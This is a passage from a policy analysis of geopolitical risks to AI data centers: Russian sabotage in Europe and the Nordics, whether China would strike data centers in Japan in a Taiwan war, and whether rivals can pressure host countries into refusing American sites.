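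Attacks on power supplies could affect data centers too. In December 2025 hackers whom investigators traced to Russian intelligence attacked about 30 Polish renewable energy sites and a plant serving nearly 500,000 customers. A deputy prime minister said Poland had come "very close" to outages, according to Euromaidan Press' *Nordic states go on alert after threat to entire region’s energy grid*. In January 2026 arson claimed by a far-left group did cut off power to about 45,000 households in Berlin, some of them for four days. Eikmanns (2026) reported in *Angriffe auf deutsches Stromnetz* that police were looking for a single named suspect after another attack on the German grid that September.

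### How doubt works against an alliance

Evidence of sabotage often emerges long after the public has lost interest. Lanchès and Rekawek added 41 cases to their list in February 2026, but only 12 had happened since their previous report. The other 29 were older incidents they had missed or couldn't yet attribute. Romanian officials took six weeks to connect a fire beside an arms plant in September 2026 to a Russian network, according to Großwald's *Romania ties the Carfil fire in Brașov to Russian sabotage* (2026).

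Using hired criminals slows attribution. Before 2022, Russian officers carried out 64 percent of the incidents in Dragonfly's records, but since 2024 they have carried out fewer than one in ten. Most recruits are unskilled, and some don't know what they are carrying or why, so arresting one may reveal little about who gave the order.

False alarms add to the doubt. People have mistaken helicopters, airplanes and even stars for hostile drones, according to ACLED's *Europe and Central Asia Overview* (2025).

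Allied governments also respond differently. By August 2026 the Baltic states had made 89 arrests in connection with 100 incidents. Germany, France and Britain together had made 69 for 210 incidents, while Finland and Bulgaria had each had 24 incidents and made no arrests. The gap comes partly from the kinds of incident, since damage by ships and drones rarely leads to an arrest, and partly from how hard the authorities look for suspects.

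Because NATO decides by consensus, small differences in judgment can prevent a joint response. If each of its 32 members independently had a 95 percent chance of finding the evidence good enough, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.95³², or about 19 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be about 72 percent. Real allies share intelligence and tend to follow the largest members, so agreement should be easier than this, but a saboteur could still prevent it by keeping a few governments unsure.

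A government can be unsure who was behind each individual case and still be confident that Russia is running a campaign. If 20 unconnected fires each had an even chance of being Russia's work, the chance that Russia was behind none of them would be about one in a million. The government could then justify responding to the series, even though it couldn't prove any one case in court. But the cases may not be independent, since one mistaken assumption by an intelligence service could inflate all 20 estimates.

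The incidents' small size also makes collective defense less likely. NATO's leaders said in 2016 that a hybrid attack could lead them to invoke Article 5, but they have never said how serious it would have to be. Russia seems to be taking advantage of this. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Assessment of the hybrid threat to Denmark*, published on October 3, judged it highly likely that Russia sees itself as in conflict with the West and keeps its hybrid methods below the threshold of armed conflict. Its campaign resembles Cold War salami tactics in this respect.

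### Did the European response reduce sabotage?

European governments have relied mostly on expulsions, sanctions and patrols. After the invasion of Ukraine, they expelled around half of the Russian intelligence officers working in Europe under diplomatic cover. In October 2024 the EU created a sanctions program for Russian sabotage and other destabilizing activities, and that December it sanctioned the first 16 people and three organizations under the program. NATO began a naval and air patrol called Baltic Sentry in January 2025.

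The expulsions probably changed who carried out the sabotage more than they reduced it. Dragonfly thinks that losing so many officers forced Moscow to hire local criminals, who are less skilled but easier to disown. Western countermeasures might explain the drop that CSIS found in early 2025, but Small Wars Journal cautions that this is hard to prove. Russia was also negotiating with the new Trump administration at the time, which gave it another reason for restraint. By the IISS count, sabotage has since risen.

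Baltic Sentry appears to have a better record, but the evidence for the patrol comes down to a few calm months in the autumn of 2025. The *Vezhen* broke a cable less than two weeks after the patrol began. The next eleven months brought only minor damage, until a cable between Helsinki and Tallinn failed on December 31, 2025. But all four earlier incidents happened between October and January, when storms are common, and the spring and summer of 2024 were also quiet without any patrol.

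Governments became tougher in 2026. In September Germany blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack on a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig airport, only weeks after it happened, and moved to close the Russian consulate in Bonn and a Russian cultural center in Berlin. In November Estonia decided to close all its border crossings with Russia over a suspected plot against a drone maker. It is too early to say whether these measures will deter further sabotage. The IISS concluded that Europe still had no durable deterrent, but that Russia had failed to achieve its main aim. Sabotage hasn't significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and European defense spending rose by about 12 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

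### American AI sites in the north

Cool weather and, in Norway, plentiful hydropower have made the Nordic countries attractive for AI data centers. Google is building a campus near Skien in southern Norway that the Modern War Institute puts at 840 megawatts, nearly as much as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, although Google may not use all of it for AI. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to rent $6.2 billion worth of AI computing in Narvik, in Norway's far north, from a local venture. Google also runs a data center at Hamina in Finland, about 40 kilometers from the Russian border, and announced a €1 billion expansion there in 2024. A $10 billion site planned outside Stockholm appears to be a Canadian investor's project, so it will count as an American data center only if American companies rent it.

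Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College warn in a Modern War Institute article that Russia may find new ways to threaten such northern sites, particularly with gray-zone attacks. They add that Russia may come to see AI data centers as strategic targets to attack or even seize in a larger war against Europe or NATO. They present this as a possibility and cite no evidence that Russia is planning it.

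The fires at arms plants and Starlink stations make it plausible that Russia could carry out such attacks. Data centers have also become targets in the war in Ukraine. By October 2026, sites inside Russia belonging to Yandex, a large Russian internet company, had been struck three times, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. Moscow could cite these strikes as a precedent.

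Russia's motive is much less clear. Slowing American AI would mainly help China, since Russia has no developer close enough to the frontier to overtake the American ones. The sabotage so far has been linked to aid to Ukraine, so a small cloud site that serves Ukraine's army is probably in more danger than a giant training campus. That could change if Ukrainian forces came to depend on models running in Norway or Finland.

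Sabotage would also do little to reduce computing power unless it destroyed the chips. If the world's AI data centers draw 20 gigawatts, the low figure used earlier, the Skien campus would account for about 4 percent of the total. Shutting it for four days, as long as the worst of the Berlin blackout, would take away about four hours' worth of the world's AI computing. Data centers also normally have backup generators, unlike the households in Berlin.

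Exposure would hurt Russia. It has already lost consulates and border crossings over attacks on European targets, and burning down an American company's campus could draw in the United States, whose support for Ukraine Moscow wants to reduce. Hiring criminals makes exposure somewhat less likely, but suspects were arrested less than a week after the Vilnius fire.

Repeated small incidents could still discourage construction. Dragonfly's most likely scenario for 2027, to which it gives a 40 percent chance, is that frequent low-level sabotage raises the cost of insurance, cybersecurity and backup plans without military escalation between states. Epoch AI thought a 10 percent increase in total costs could stop some planned projects. Guards and fences are unlikely to add that much, but lenders worried about sabotage might. If they charged one percentage point more interest on the whole cost of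 a $10 billion campus, the owner would pay another $100 million a year, or $1 billion over ten years, even if nobody ever attacked the site.

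## Would China strike data centers in Japan during a war over Taiwan?

China probably wouldn't attack data centers in Japan early in a war over Taiwan, because its missiles would be more useful against air bases and the loss of AI computing power would take too long to affect the fighting. The danger would grow if the war dragged on. Striking a data center in peacetime could start a war with both Japan and the United States, but it would add little to China's risk once Chinese missiles had hit American bases in Japan.

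China is a better test of the weak-link argument than Iran because it could attack American territory instead of an ally's. *Concrete Sky*, a Hudson Institute study by Walton and Shugart, notes that Chinese forces can strike airfields even in the continental United States.

### What Chinese military authors recommend

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has published a great deal about how it expects to win wars. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), a RAND report, analyzes Chinese military textbooks, articles and policy papers. PLA writers see modern war as a contest between "operational systems," each of which connects commanders, sensors, weapons and supplies. In their view, an army that can paralyze its enemy's system doesn't have to destroy all of the enemy's troops. PLA writers took this lesson from the American-led wars against Iraq in 1991 and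 Serbia in 1999.

They recommend four kinds of target, roughly in this order of importance:

1. The flow of information, including data links and important network sites.
2. Essential functions such as command, reconnaissance and firepower.
3. The physical networks that support those functions.
4. The timing of operations, so that the enemy takes longer to find a target, attack it and check the result.

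The general theory is official doctrine, though PLA authors still debate the details. *PLA Systems Attack*, a 2026 presentation by Wuthnow, lists it among the PLA's core concepts. Engstrom warns that much of it was aspirational in 2018. Disabling whole networks, for instance, could take many precise strikes over a wide area.

It is only an inference that the doctrine covers AI data centers, since the works Engstrom cites on it mostly date from 2001 to 2015, before armed forces used commercial AI models. A cloud site that carried American military data might count as an important network site. If American forces in the region were using an AI model to help choose targets, as they reportedly did in the Iran war, losing access to it would slow them down. But PLA authors also advise planners to look for bottlenecks by working out how much each target affects the enemy's whole system, and a data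 center isn't a bottleneck if another site can take over its work within hours. It is not publicly known whether American commanders depend on any particular building in Japan.

*Has China Been Practicing Preemptive Missile Strikes Against U.S. Bases?* (Shugart, 2017) lists command centers, communications hubs, air and naval bases, fuel depots and electrical power centers among the potential targets of China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles. The list doesn't include data centers, but the presence of power centers suggests that Chinese planners don't limit themselves to purely military sites. Chinese writings on missile campaigns also favor surprise and striking first. China officially follows a policy of "active defense," but it could treat a political challenge to its sovereignty, such as one over Taiwan, as the enemy's first shot.

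### Practice targets in the desert

Satellite images suggest that China has rehearsed attacks on bases in Japan. Shugart describes images from 2013 that seem to show three targets the size of American destroyers in a mock port in western China. The port was nearly a mirror image of the inner harbor at Yokosuka, the American naval base near Tokyo, and what looked like an impact crater lay among the targets. Shugart infers that China was practicing a surprise attack, because a fleet with any warning would have put to sea. But Beijing may also have wanted Americans to see the targets and worry.

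Later images fit this interpretation. The Maritime Executive's *China's Newest Target-Practice "Ship" Looks Exactly Like a U.S. Destroyer* (2026) reported several impact marks on a mock-up of three destroyers in a port resembling Yokosuka. International Business Times reported that China had apparently destroyed a replica of a Japanese early-warning aircraft at a site in Xinjiang.

The images are good evidence that China is preparing to be able to attack Japan, but armed forces practice for many wars that their leaders never start. The images provide no evidence about whether China would strike data centers. Shugart identified a possible mock electrical substation among the targets, but none of these reports mentions a mock data center.

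### What the war games and studies found

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, run 24 times for CSIS under different assumptions. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. In the game, China's long-range missiles badly damaged air bases in Japan (Task & Purpose, *War game shows just how brutal China’s battle for Taiwan would be*). The United States needed those bases to bring its fighter aircraft into the battle, but lost many aircraft on the ground there.

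The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that if China committed enough missiles, it could close airfields in Japan for at least 11.7 days and those in Guam and other Pacific islands for at least 1.7 days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Report highlights vulnerability of US military airfields in Indo-Pacific* (2024). It could disrupt American operations for much longer by preventing the use of runways for aerial refueling. The study, *Cratering Effects*, concluded that no combination of American countermeasures was likely to solve the problem. It warned that Beijing might expect to hold off American airpower long enough to achieve a quick fait accompli in Taiwan.

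Newer studies largely agree about the bases. Walton and Shugart found in January 2025 that most airfields used by American forces lacked hardened shelters and were highly vulnerable even to small strikes. Their example, reported in The Japan Times (2025), is Iwakuni, a Marine Corps air station in western Japan where China could knock out the aircraft and their fuel. In 2026 the Stimson Center's *Runway Trap* adapted the earlier runway model to Taiwan's own airfields. The model simulates waves of missiles and calculates how many hours the runways would be unusable, given estimates of missile defenses and repair crews.

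These studies show why China would want to attack bases in Japan, but they can't establish that its leaders would decide to, because American analysts designed the games and made the assumptions. They also provide little evidence about data centers, since the losses reported from the CSIS invasion game are ships, aircraft and troops, and the Stimson and Hudson studies are about airfields.

A war might also begin more slowly. CSIS's *Report Launch* describes a different game that CSIS ran 26 times, in which China blockades Taiwan. Such a blockade could begin with Chinese coast guard and militia vessels boarding merchant ships, with no missiles fired. In a December 2025 exercise, China practiced a blockade and operations to keep outside forces away, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report* (2025). During such a blockade, China would have a strong reason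 to leave Japan alone, at least at first.

### Whether to attack Japan at all

If Beijing attacks the bases in Japan at the start of the war, it may destroy much of the airpower that the United States could send to Taiwan's aid. But it also brings Japan into the war and makes it almost impossible for an American president to stay out. If it waits, it may keep one or both countries out, but American aircraft will have time to disperse or start flying missions over the strait.

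China can't easily attack Japan's forces without involving the United States. Asia Times' *Japan's no longer ambiguous stance on Taiwan* (2025) points out that over 55,000 American military personnel are stationed in Japan, and that strikes on Japanese bases could hit them directly or indirectly. This would make China hesitate even if Japan acted first and Washington was still undecided.

China could also hope that Japan would restrict the use of American bases on its territory. Under an exchange of notes from 1960, the United States must consult Japan before launching combat operations from them, unless it is responding to an attack on Japan. A Chinese strike on a data center near Tokyo would be such an attack, so it would remove the need for consultation while leaving the runways intact. The strike would therefore be foolish if China wanted to keep Japan out of the war. Even if China had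 decided to bring Japan in, it would do better to hit the bases first.

### American-linked data centers in Japan

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run cloud data centers in Japan, mostly around Tokyo and Osaka. In 2024 Amazon announced plans to invest ¥2.26 trillion (then about $15 billion) in its Japanese cloud by 2027, while Microsoft announced $2.9 billion over two years and Oracle more than $8 billion over ten. Much of this capacity runs ordinary software for banks, manufacturers and shops. Japan's government has approved all four companies as suppliers for its shared cloud, so an attack could also interrupt public services.

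The AI work in these buildings seems to be mainly inference. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude from Tokyo and Osaka to customers who want their data to stay in Japan. Some of the larger AI projects belong to Japanese companies. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, has been turning a former display panel factory near Osaka into an AI data center with a planned initial capacity of about 150 megawatts. It also plans a site of about 300 megawatts in Hokkaido, which would still be only about a third as large as Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

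The companies don't publish how many AI chips they keep in Japan, so Japan's share of American frontier compute is unknown. It is probably small, since Japan is one of many countries that together make up 5 percent in MUFG's chart. There is no public sign that an American developer trains its best models there.

Japanese customers also have better backup options than Amazon's customers had in the Gulf. Tokyo and Osaka are about 400 kilometers apart, and a bank that must keep its data in the country can store copies in both. China could strike data centers in both cities, but that would take more weapons and look much more like an attack on the whole country.

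China would have options elsewhere in Asia that it would lack in Japan. The Modern War Institute article on data centers as targets suggests that an invading force might want to seize new AI data centers in southern Taiwan intact. In Johor, a fast-growing data center hub in Malaysia, China might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to their servers. In Japan, China could neither capture the chips nor expect the government to hand them over, so it would have to destroy or disable the sites.

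### Before and after the bases are hit

The extra risk of striking a data center depends on how much of the war China is already fighting. Suppose a war against both the United States and Japan would do China 100 units of harm, in the same kind of arbitrary units as before. The table's percentages are illustrative guesses at the chance of such a war with and without a strike on a data center in Japan.

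| Situation before the strike | Chance of war with both, without the strike | Chance with the strike | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1% | 60% | 59 |
| China is fighting only Taiwan | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| The United States has joined, but Japan has not | 80% | 95% | 15 |
| China is already attacking bases in Japan | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the data center is worth 2 to China, the strike is worthwhile only in the last row. Even if it is worth 10, like the most valuable sites in the earlier examples, the strike is a mistake in the other three rows. A peacetime attack would destroy one building and carry almost the entire risk of a war with two strong opponents.

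The zero in the last row is too low, because the United States and Japan could still fight harder, and 2 percent more damage to China would cancel a gain of 2. They might, for example, begin striking China's own data centers. China can't freely buy American chips to replace those it loses, so it would have good reason not to start an exchange of strikes on data centers.

Japanese and American leaders might also see a strike on data centers in greater Tokyo, unlike one on a remote airfield, as the start of a campaign against cities. Many people live near these data centers, and a missile that missed or broke apart could kill some of them.

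### Other uses for the missiles

China has far more missiles than it once did. In 2015 RAND projected that it could have 108 to 274 medium-range ballistic missiles by 2017. By 2023 the Pentagon estimated that it had about 1,000. Shugart (2024) told a congressional commission that China's conventional missile force was by far the largest in the world and still growing quickly. But in a war over Taiwan, China would also have many targets, including airfields, ports, ships, air defenses and command centers from Taiwan to Guam.

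The Stimson estimate gives a rough idea of what China would give up by diverting missiles from airfields to data centers. Under that estimate, airfields in Japan would be closed for 11.7 days, or about 280 hours. If the length of the closure were proportional to the number of missiles, using 1 percent of them on data centers would give American and Japanese aircraft nearly three more hours of runway use. Those hours could matter a great deal to the ships crossing the strait in the first days of an invasion.

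Losing AI compute would hardly affect the first days of the war. If the world's AI data centers draw 20 gigawatts, a 300-megawatt site is 1.5 percent of the total, and by the earlier formula its loss would set global AI compute back about six days. The loss would affect weapons or strategy much later, if at all, because researchers would have needed time to build better models with that compute, and the armed forces would have needed time to adopt them. A data center supporting military operations at the time would be a more valuable target, unless its owner could quickly move the work elsewhere.

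China's limited supply of missiles does not fully protect data centers in Japan. Iran disabled two sites in the UAE with a few cheap drones, and China could also use sabotage or cyberattacks. After several weeks of war, China might have run out of better targets within reach.

A long war would also make existing chips more valuable, because fighting around Taiwan would probably interrupt the supply of new ones. The six-day estimate assumes that supply continues. If it stopped, the lost 1.5 percent could not be replaced until deliveries resumed. Even then, if China wanted to slow American AI, it would gain far more by attacking sites in the United States.

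China might strike a data center in Japan to put pressure on Tokyo. The Rocket Force's doctrine includes coercion as well as destruction, and Chinese military writings have expressed great confidence that missiles could make Japan limit American use of naval bases there. An outage at banks and government offices would disrupt the lives of people who live far from any base. But it could just as easily anger them as frighten them, and the first missiles to hit Japan would already have given Tokyo most of its reasons to fight.

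### How Japan could respond

Japan's constitution renounces war, and for decades its governments held that the country could use force only if it was attacked. Laws passed in 2015 loosened this rule. Japan's Self-Defense Forces may now also fight when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival, which Japanese officials call a "survival-threatening situation." They may do so only if no other suitable response exists, and they may use only the force necessary.

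On November 7, 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could be such a situation. No sitting prime minister had ever given so specific an example for a crisis over Taiwan, according to *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026). The PLA's newspaper warned that intervening could turn all of Japan into a battlefield, Nurmamat reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

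Beijing then applied economic pressure. It banned Japanese seafood again, warned tourists not to visit Japan and restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 metric tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 in the same period of 2026. Takaichi still hadn't retracted the remark a year later. At a press conference in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, she said Japan's basic position on Taiwan had not changed and declined to discuss hypothetical cases, according to *Time for Takaichi to retract her erroneous ‘survival-threatening situation’ remarks* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Global Times. Japan Today reported in *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines* that she left without formal talks with President Xi Jinping.

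The dispute is about whether Japan would fight if China attacked someone else. A missile strike on a data center in Japan would be an attack on Japanese territory, so Japan could respond without relying on the 2015 laws, and the American treaty commitment would apply as well. China would thus resolve the uncertainty it has spent a year trying to exploit, and in Washington's favor. A cyberattack or an unexplained fire would leave Japan more room to hesitate.

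Japan is also acquiring the means to strike back. It plans to raise defense spending to about 2 percent of GDP and has adopted a "counterstrike" policy of attacking launch sites and other military targets on enemy territory after an attack on Japan (Militarnyi's *Japan vs. China*). Its improved Type 12 missile has a range of about 1,000 kilometers, enough to reach the Chinese coast from southwestern Japan. Japan has also ordered up to 400 American Tomahawks, which fly farther. The PLA's newspaper criticizes Japan for what it says are more than ten types of missile in development or entering service, with ranges of up to 3,000 kilometers (PLA Daily's *Saber rattling about militarily intervening in the Taiwan Strait situation*).

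These missiles probably couldn't stop a Chinese bombardment, because China has many more missiles and can move its launchers. Japan could do more harm by using its submarines to attack the invasion fleet and its navy to help the United States cut off China's energy imports at the Strait of Malacca, a measure that Asia Times says American planners have considered in war games. For a Chinese commander trying to keep ships moving across the Taiwan Strait, the threat from Japan's submarines alone would be a strong reason not to strike a data center.

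## Can a rival frighten hosts into refusing American data centers?

Threats alone probably won't make many hosts refuse American data centers. No Gulf government is known to have cancelled one since Iran's attacks in March 2026, and several moved closer to Washington. Frightened hosts have more often let the Americans stay but limited what they could do, or urged Washington to hold back. Threats would be more likely to work where voters already dislike a project, or where the host isn't an American ally and wants to stay neutral.

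### When threats divide allies

A wedge strategy is an attempt to prevent, weaken or break up an opposing alliance. A state can reward a country for keeping its distance from an ally, or punish it for staying close. Crawford (2011) argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* that the wedge strategies likely to have significant effects use rewards. In 1939, for example, Hitler kept Stalin from joining Britain and France by offering him territory in Eastern Europe. Crawford expects rewards to work best when the aim is modest, such as keeping a country neutral, and when the country already leans that way. Threats may alarm a country into seeking more protection.

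Izumikawa considers coercion just as viable as rewards. In this view, governments usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when an alliance gravely threatens them and they have too little to offer. The Eisenhower administration kept up an economic embargo on China in 1953, which led Beijing to ask for Soviet help when Moscow was struggling to meet needs at home. The resulting friction contributed to the later Sino-Soviet split.

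Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg (2022) compared nine cases in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*. Their category of subversion covers interference in a country's domestic politics.

| Divider and target | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Turkey, 2016–19 | Rewards | Success |
| United States and Egypt, 1970s | Coercion, then rewards | Success |
| China and South Korea, 2013–17 | Rewards, then coercion | Mixed |
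| China and the Philippines, 2016–21 | Both at once | Mixed |
| Russia and Germany, 2014–18 | Rewards, then subversion | Failure |
| Russia and Greece, 2018–19 | Subversion | Failure |
| China and Australia, 2016–21 | Subversion, then coercion | Failure with backlash |
| Germany and France, 1904–06 | Coercion | Failure with backlash |
| China and Taiwan, 1954–55 | Coercion | Failure with backlash |

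The two clear successes involved rewards, while coercion backfired in both cases where it was used alone. In one of those, China shelled Quemoy in 1954. Mao had told colleagues that July to look for ways to prevent a defense treaty between the United States and Taiwan, but the attack helped persuade Washington to sign one. Nine cases are a small sample, though, and if Izumikawa is right that governments resort to coercion when they have little to offer, coercion will have a worse record partly because governments use it in harder cases.

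Glenn Snyder wrote that an ally may fear abandonment, meaning that its patron won't help when needed, or entrapment, meaning that its patron will drag it into a war. Moving closer to the patron eases the fear of abandonment but worsens the fear of entrapment. A rival that threatens a host is trying to increase the host's fear of entrapment, but the threat also increases the host's need for protection.

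A host's choice also depends on whether refusing would make it safer. It has reason to refuse a data center if

(h − r) × D > V

where h is the chance of an attack if it accepts the data center, r the chance if it refuses, D the damage it would suffer and V the value of the project. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that D is 50, V is 10 and h is 40 percent. If refusing would cut the chance of attack to 10 percent, the host would avoid an expected loss of 15 and should refuse. If refusing would cut it only to 30 percent, the host would avoid a loss of 5 and should keep the project. A rival therefore has to convince the host both that it will attack if defied and that it will leave the host alone otherwise.

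### Spy planes, warships, troops and missile defenses

On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane that had taken off from Peshawar in Pakistan and was due to land at Bodø in Norway. Khrushchev threatened to strike the bases that such planes used, and reportedly told Pakistan's ambassador that the Soviets had circled Peshawar in red on their maps. Norway protested to Washington and asked it to prevent another such flight. Pakistan let the Americans keep a listening station near Peshawar. It gave no notice of ending the lease until 1968, after the United States had cut off arms during Pakistan's 1965 war with India.

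Japan asked the United States in July 1960 to remove the U-2s based there, and the planes left almost at once. Soviet threats probably contributed, but mass protests over Japan's new security treaty with the United States had also just forced the prime minister to announce his resignation. The treaty survived, and none of the three countries left its alliance with Washington. The threats mattered most for a single activity that was easy to give up, since Eisenhower had already stopped the flights over the Soviet Union in May.

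New Zealand went further because of domestic politics, without any rival threatening it. The Labour Party won the 1984 election on an antinuclear platform, and in February 1985 its government turned away an American destroyer because Washington wouldn't say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its defense obligations to New Zealand the next year, but Parliament still wrote the antinuclear policy into law in 1987.

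Domestic politics also decided Turkey's vote of March 1, 2003, on whether to let about 62,000 American troops cross the country to invade Iraq. Washington had offered billions of dollars in aid, but most Turks opposed the war, and many remembered the economic damage from the Gulf War of 1991. The motion won 264 votes to 250, but 19 abstentions left it three short of the majority it needed, and American planners had to give up their northern invasion route. Turkey stayed in the alliance, and later that month its parliament opened Turkish airspace to American aircraft.

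Foreign pressure was strongest in South Korea. In June 2014 the American commander there proposed deploying THAAD, a missile-defense system. China objected, and President Park Geun-hye avoided the subject in public for a year and a half. She changed course after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in January 2016 and agreed to the deployment that July.

China responded by banning South Korean pop music and television dramas, discouraging tourism and holding up goods at customs. It was especially hard on Lotte, which had provided land for the system. By April 2017 it had forced about 90 percent of Lotte's supermarkets in China to close, often for supposed fire safety violations, and Lotte eventually sold them all. The first part of the system began operating that month anyway. Park's successor, Moon Jae-in, paused the rest for an environmental review, then ordered its immediate deployment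 after a North Korean missile test in July.

China did win some concessions. In October 2017 South Korea said that it wasn't considering more THAAD deployments and would not join an American-led regional missile-defense system or a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. But the share of South Koreans who saw China as a reliable partner fell from 33 percent in 2016 to 14 percent in 2019. Wallsh and colleagues call the outcome mixed. North Korea's tests determined whether THAAD was deployed, and Chinese pressure helped to limit South Korea's later commitments.

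China's treatment of Lotte shows that a rival can punish the company that provides a site as well as the government that permits it. Many companies that sell land, electricity or buildings to American AI developers also do business in China, so they could face similar pressure.

Voters can stop a data center without any foreign threat. In 2022 Meta dropped plans for a very large one at Zeewolde in the Netherlands after local and national politicians turned against it, mainly over electricity and land. A rival could add fear of attack to such complaints and might need to change only a few votes.

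### How the Gulf states reacted

Pape argued in March 2026 that Iran was making it politically harder to host American forces and trying to divide Gulf rulers from their publics. Others expected the strikes to backfire. On the second day of the war, FDD's *Iran's Desperate Gamble* (2026) predicted that continued attacks on civilian and energy sites might lead Gulf governments to give American forces more access to their bases. Three days later, in *Iran Is Pushing Its Neighbors Toward the United States*, Hamzawy (2026) argued for the Carnegie Endowment that Iran wanted its neighbors to demand an end to the war but would only isolate itself.

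The governments mostly moved in the direction these critics predicted. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had at first ruled out American attacks on Iran from their territory, according to the law firm Steptoe. By mid-March, Gulf governments that had urged Washington to avoid the war were reportedly asking it not to stop partway through. Dana Stroul, a former Pentagon official, writes in *The Middle East Power Paradox* (2026) that Iran's attempt to split the Gulf states from Washington had the opposite effect. Some of them let American forces launch strikes from their soil, according to the article as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026).

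Some then attacked Iran themselves. The Soufan Center's *Widening War Carries Risks for Tehran as Well as Washington* (2026) reports that Bahrain and Kuwait joined the UAE in a quiet bombing raid on Iranian military targets in July. The UAE had reportedly been striking Iran for several months. Saudi Arabia avoided striking Iranian territory but joined the United States in bombing Iranian-backed militias in Iraq.

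Iran had given its neighbors little reason to think that keeping their distance from the United States would protect them. The Center for American Progress notes that Saudi Arabia and Qatar had signaled neutrality and did not help with the first American strikes, but Iran attacked them anyway. In the formula's terms, Iran kept r close to h, and a government that expects to be attacked either way may as well have American air defenses.

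Iran had more success in getting the hosts to restrain Washington. In late July it threatened their desalination plants, which supply much of their drinking water, if Trump went ahead with a large planned attack. Gulf leaders persuaded him to drop the plan and give Oman's talks with Iran more time. The Soufan Center concludes that attacks on the Gulf did put pressure on Trump, as Iran expected, but were riskier for Iran than it had assumed.

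Gulf hosts still fear entrapment. *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026) reported that the leaders who met Trump in New York in September worried about both more war and less American protection. These are almost exactly Snyder's two fears. *Trump's Iran threat renews Gulf fears of a war it didn't choose* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by November, officials at a security conference in Bahrain expected another war that Washington would start and that would mostly hurt the Gulf. According to Emile Hokayem of the IISS, Iran's message to the Gulf states was that American bases "didn't protect you, they exposed you."

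The Gulf states also don't act as one. *The Future of the Gulf's Security Order* (Alhenaki, 2026) describes the UAE as moving closer to the United States and Israel, while Saudi Arabia keeps its American partnership and builds military ties with Turkey and Pakistan. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why the Gulf states won't side with America* points out that Iran can still threaten Gulf energy and shipping, so its neighbors have a lasting reason to seek an accommodation. The Gulf states have therefore moved closer to Washington militarily while still trying to get along with Tehran.

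There is much less evidence about the public. Gulf rulers don't face elections that could remove them, so dividing them from their publics can't work as it did in New Zealand. Bahrain may be the most exposed, since its Sunni monarchy crushed mass protests led largely by the Shiite community in 2011, and strikes on the American naval base there caused damage near residential areas. But there is no sign so far that public anger has forced any Gulf government to close a base or stop a data center.

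American forces might leave for other reasons. AGSI's *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary* reports that Washington now has to decide which damaged bases are worth rebuilding, and that ships which used to rely on Bahrain have been going to Diego Garcia, more than 2,000 miles away. If Washington decided that a base was too costly to defend, Iran would get the withdrawal it wants without changing the host's mind.

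### What happened to the data center projects

Gulf governments were just as firm about AI. In early May the Emirati ambassador, Yousef al-Otaiba, told a Washington conference that the UAE was "doubling down" on American technology. Officials in the region also told Soliman that they wouldn't slow their projects (*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, 2026). They have good reason to sound confident even if they have doubts, because hesitation could scare off investors.

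Their actions are more informative than their statements, and so far the two are consistent. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that Emirati officials were likely to spread the five-gigawatt campus over several sites. They still expected to finish the one-gigawatt first phase, with 200 megawatts due to start operating in 2026. Reuters couldn't establish whether the changes would delay the later phases.

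American companies were more cautious than the governments. Most of the large cloud companies said little about their plans in the spring, and some were waiting to see how the war went, according to Soliman. The investment firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead. Gulf governments often provide the capital for such projects, so the American partners have less to lose. That makes it easier for the companies to stay, but also less expensive to leave if the fighting gets worse.

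The Gulf's experience is therefore evidence that even real attacks, let alone threats, won't make a host refuse American data centers. But the Gulf states are unusually hard to frighten into refusing. They see AI as a replacement for oil income, and the UAE has already cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. They also host American bases, which would give Iran a reason to attack even if they refused the data centers. A host without American bases would gain more safety by refusing.

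### Why Johor may be easier to pressure

Malaysia is such a host. Data center companies have turned to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, because Singapore has little land or power left for them. The Modern War Institute article describes a direct attack as hard to imagine, but suggests that China might press Malaysia to shut American companies out of their servers during a wider war. It says China might also try to restrict the flow of data from Johor to Singapore, which gives the American military logistical support.

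Crawford's conditions for success are mostly met. Malaysia has no defense treaty with the United States and prefers not to take sides between the great powers, so China would be asking it to stay neutral. China is also Malaysia's largest trading partner, so it can offer a lot. Malaysia could present the restriction as a way to keep out of the war and lift it afterward.

China has less reason to try in peacetime. *Why China Coerces Asia Pacific Secondary States*, a dissertation, describes coercion as a last resort that Beijing uses when a smaller state seriously weakens China's military position and inducements have failed. A data center might weaken it that much if its servers helped American commanders during a war over Taiwan, but not if they only streamed video to Singapore.

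Malaysia would also have to consider what it would lose. Washington could stop approving chip exports to the country, and other foreign investors might wonder whether their property was safe. Chinese companies have invested in Johor too, so Beijing would want restrictions only on American companies. Malaysia would find it harder to describe such a policy as neutral.

### What a host can demand or forbid

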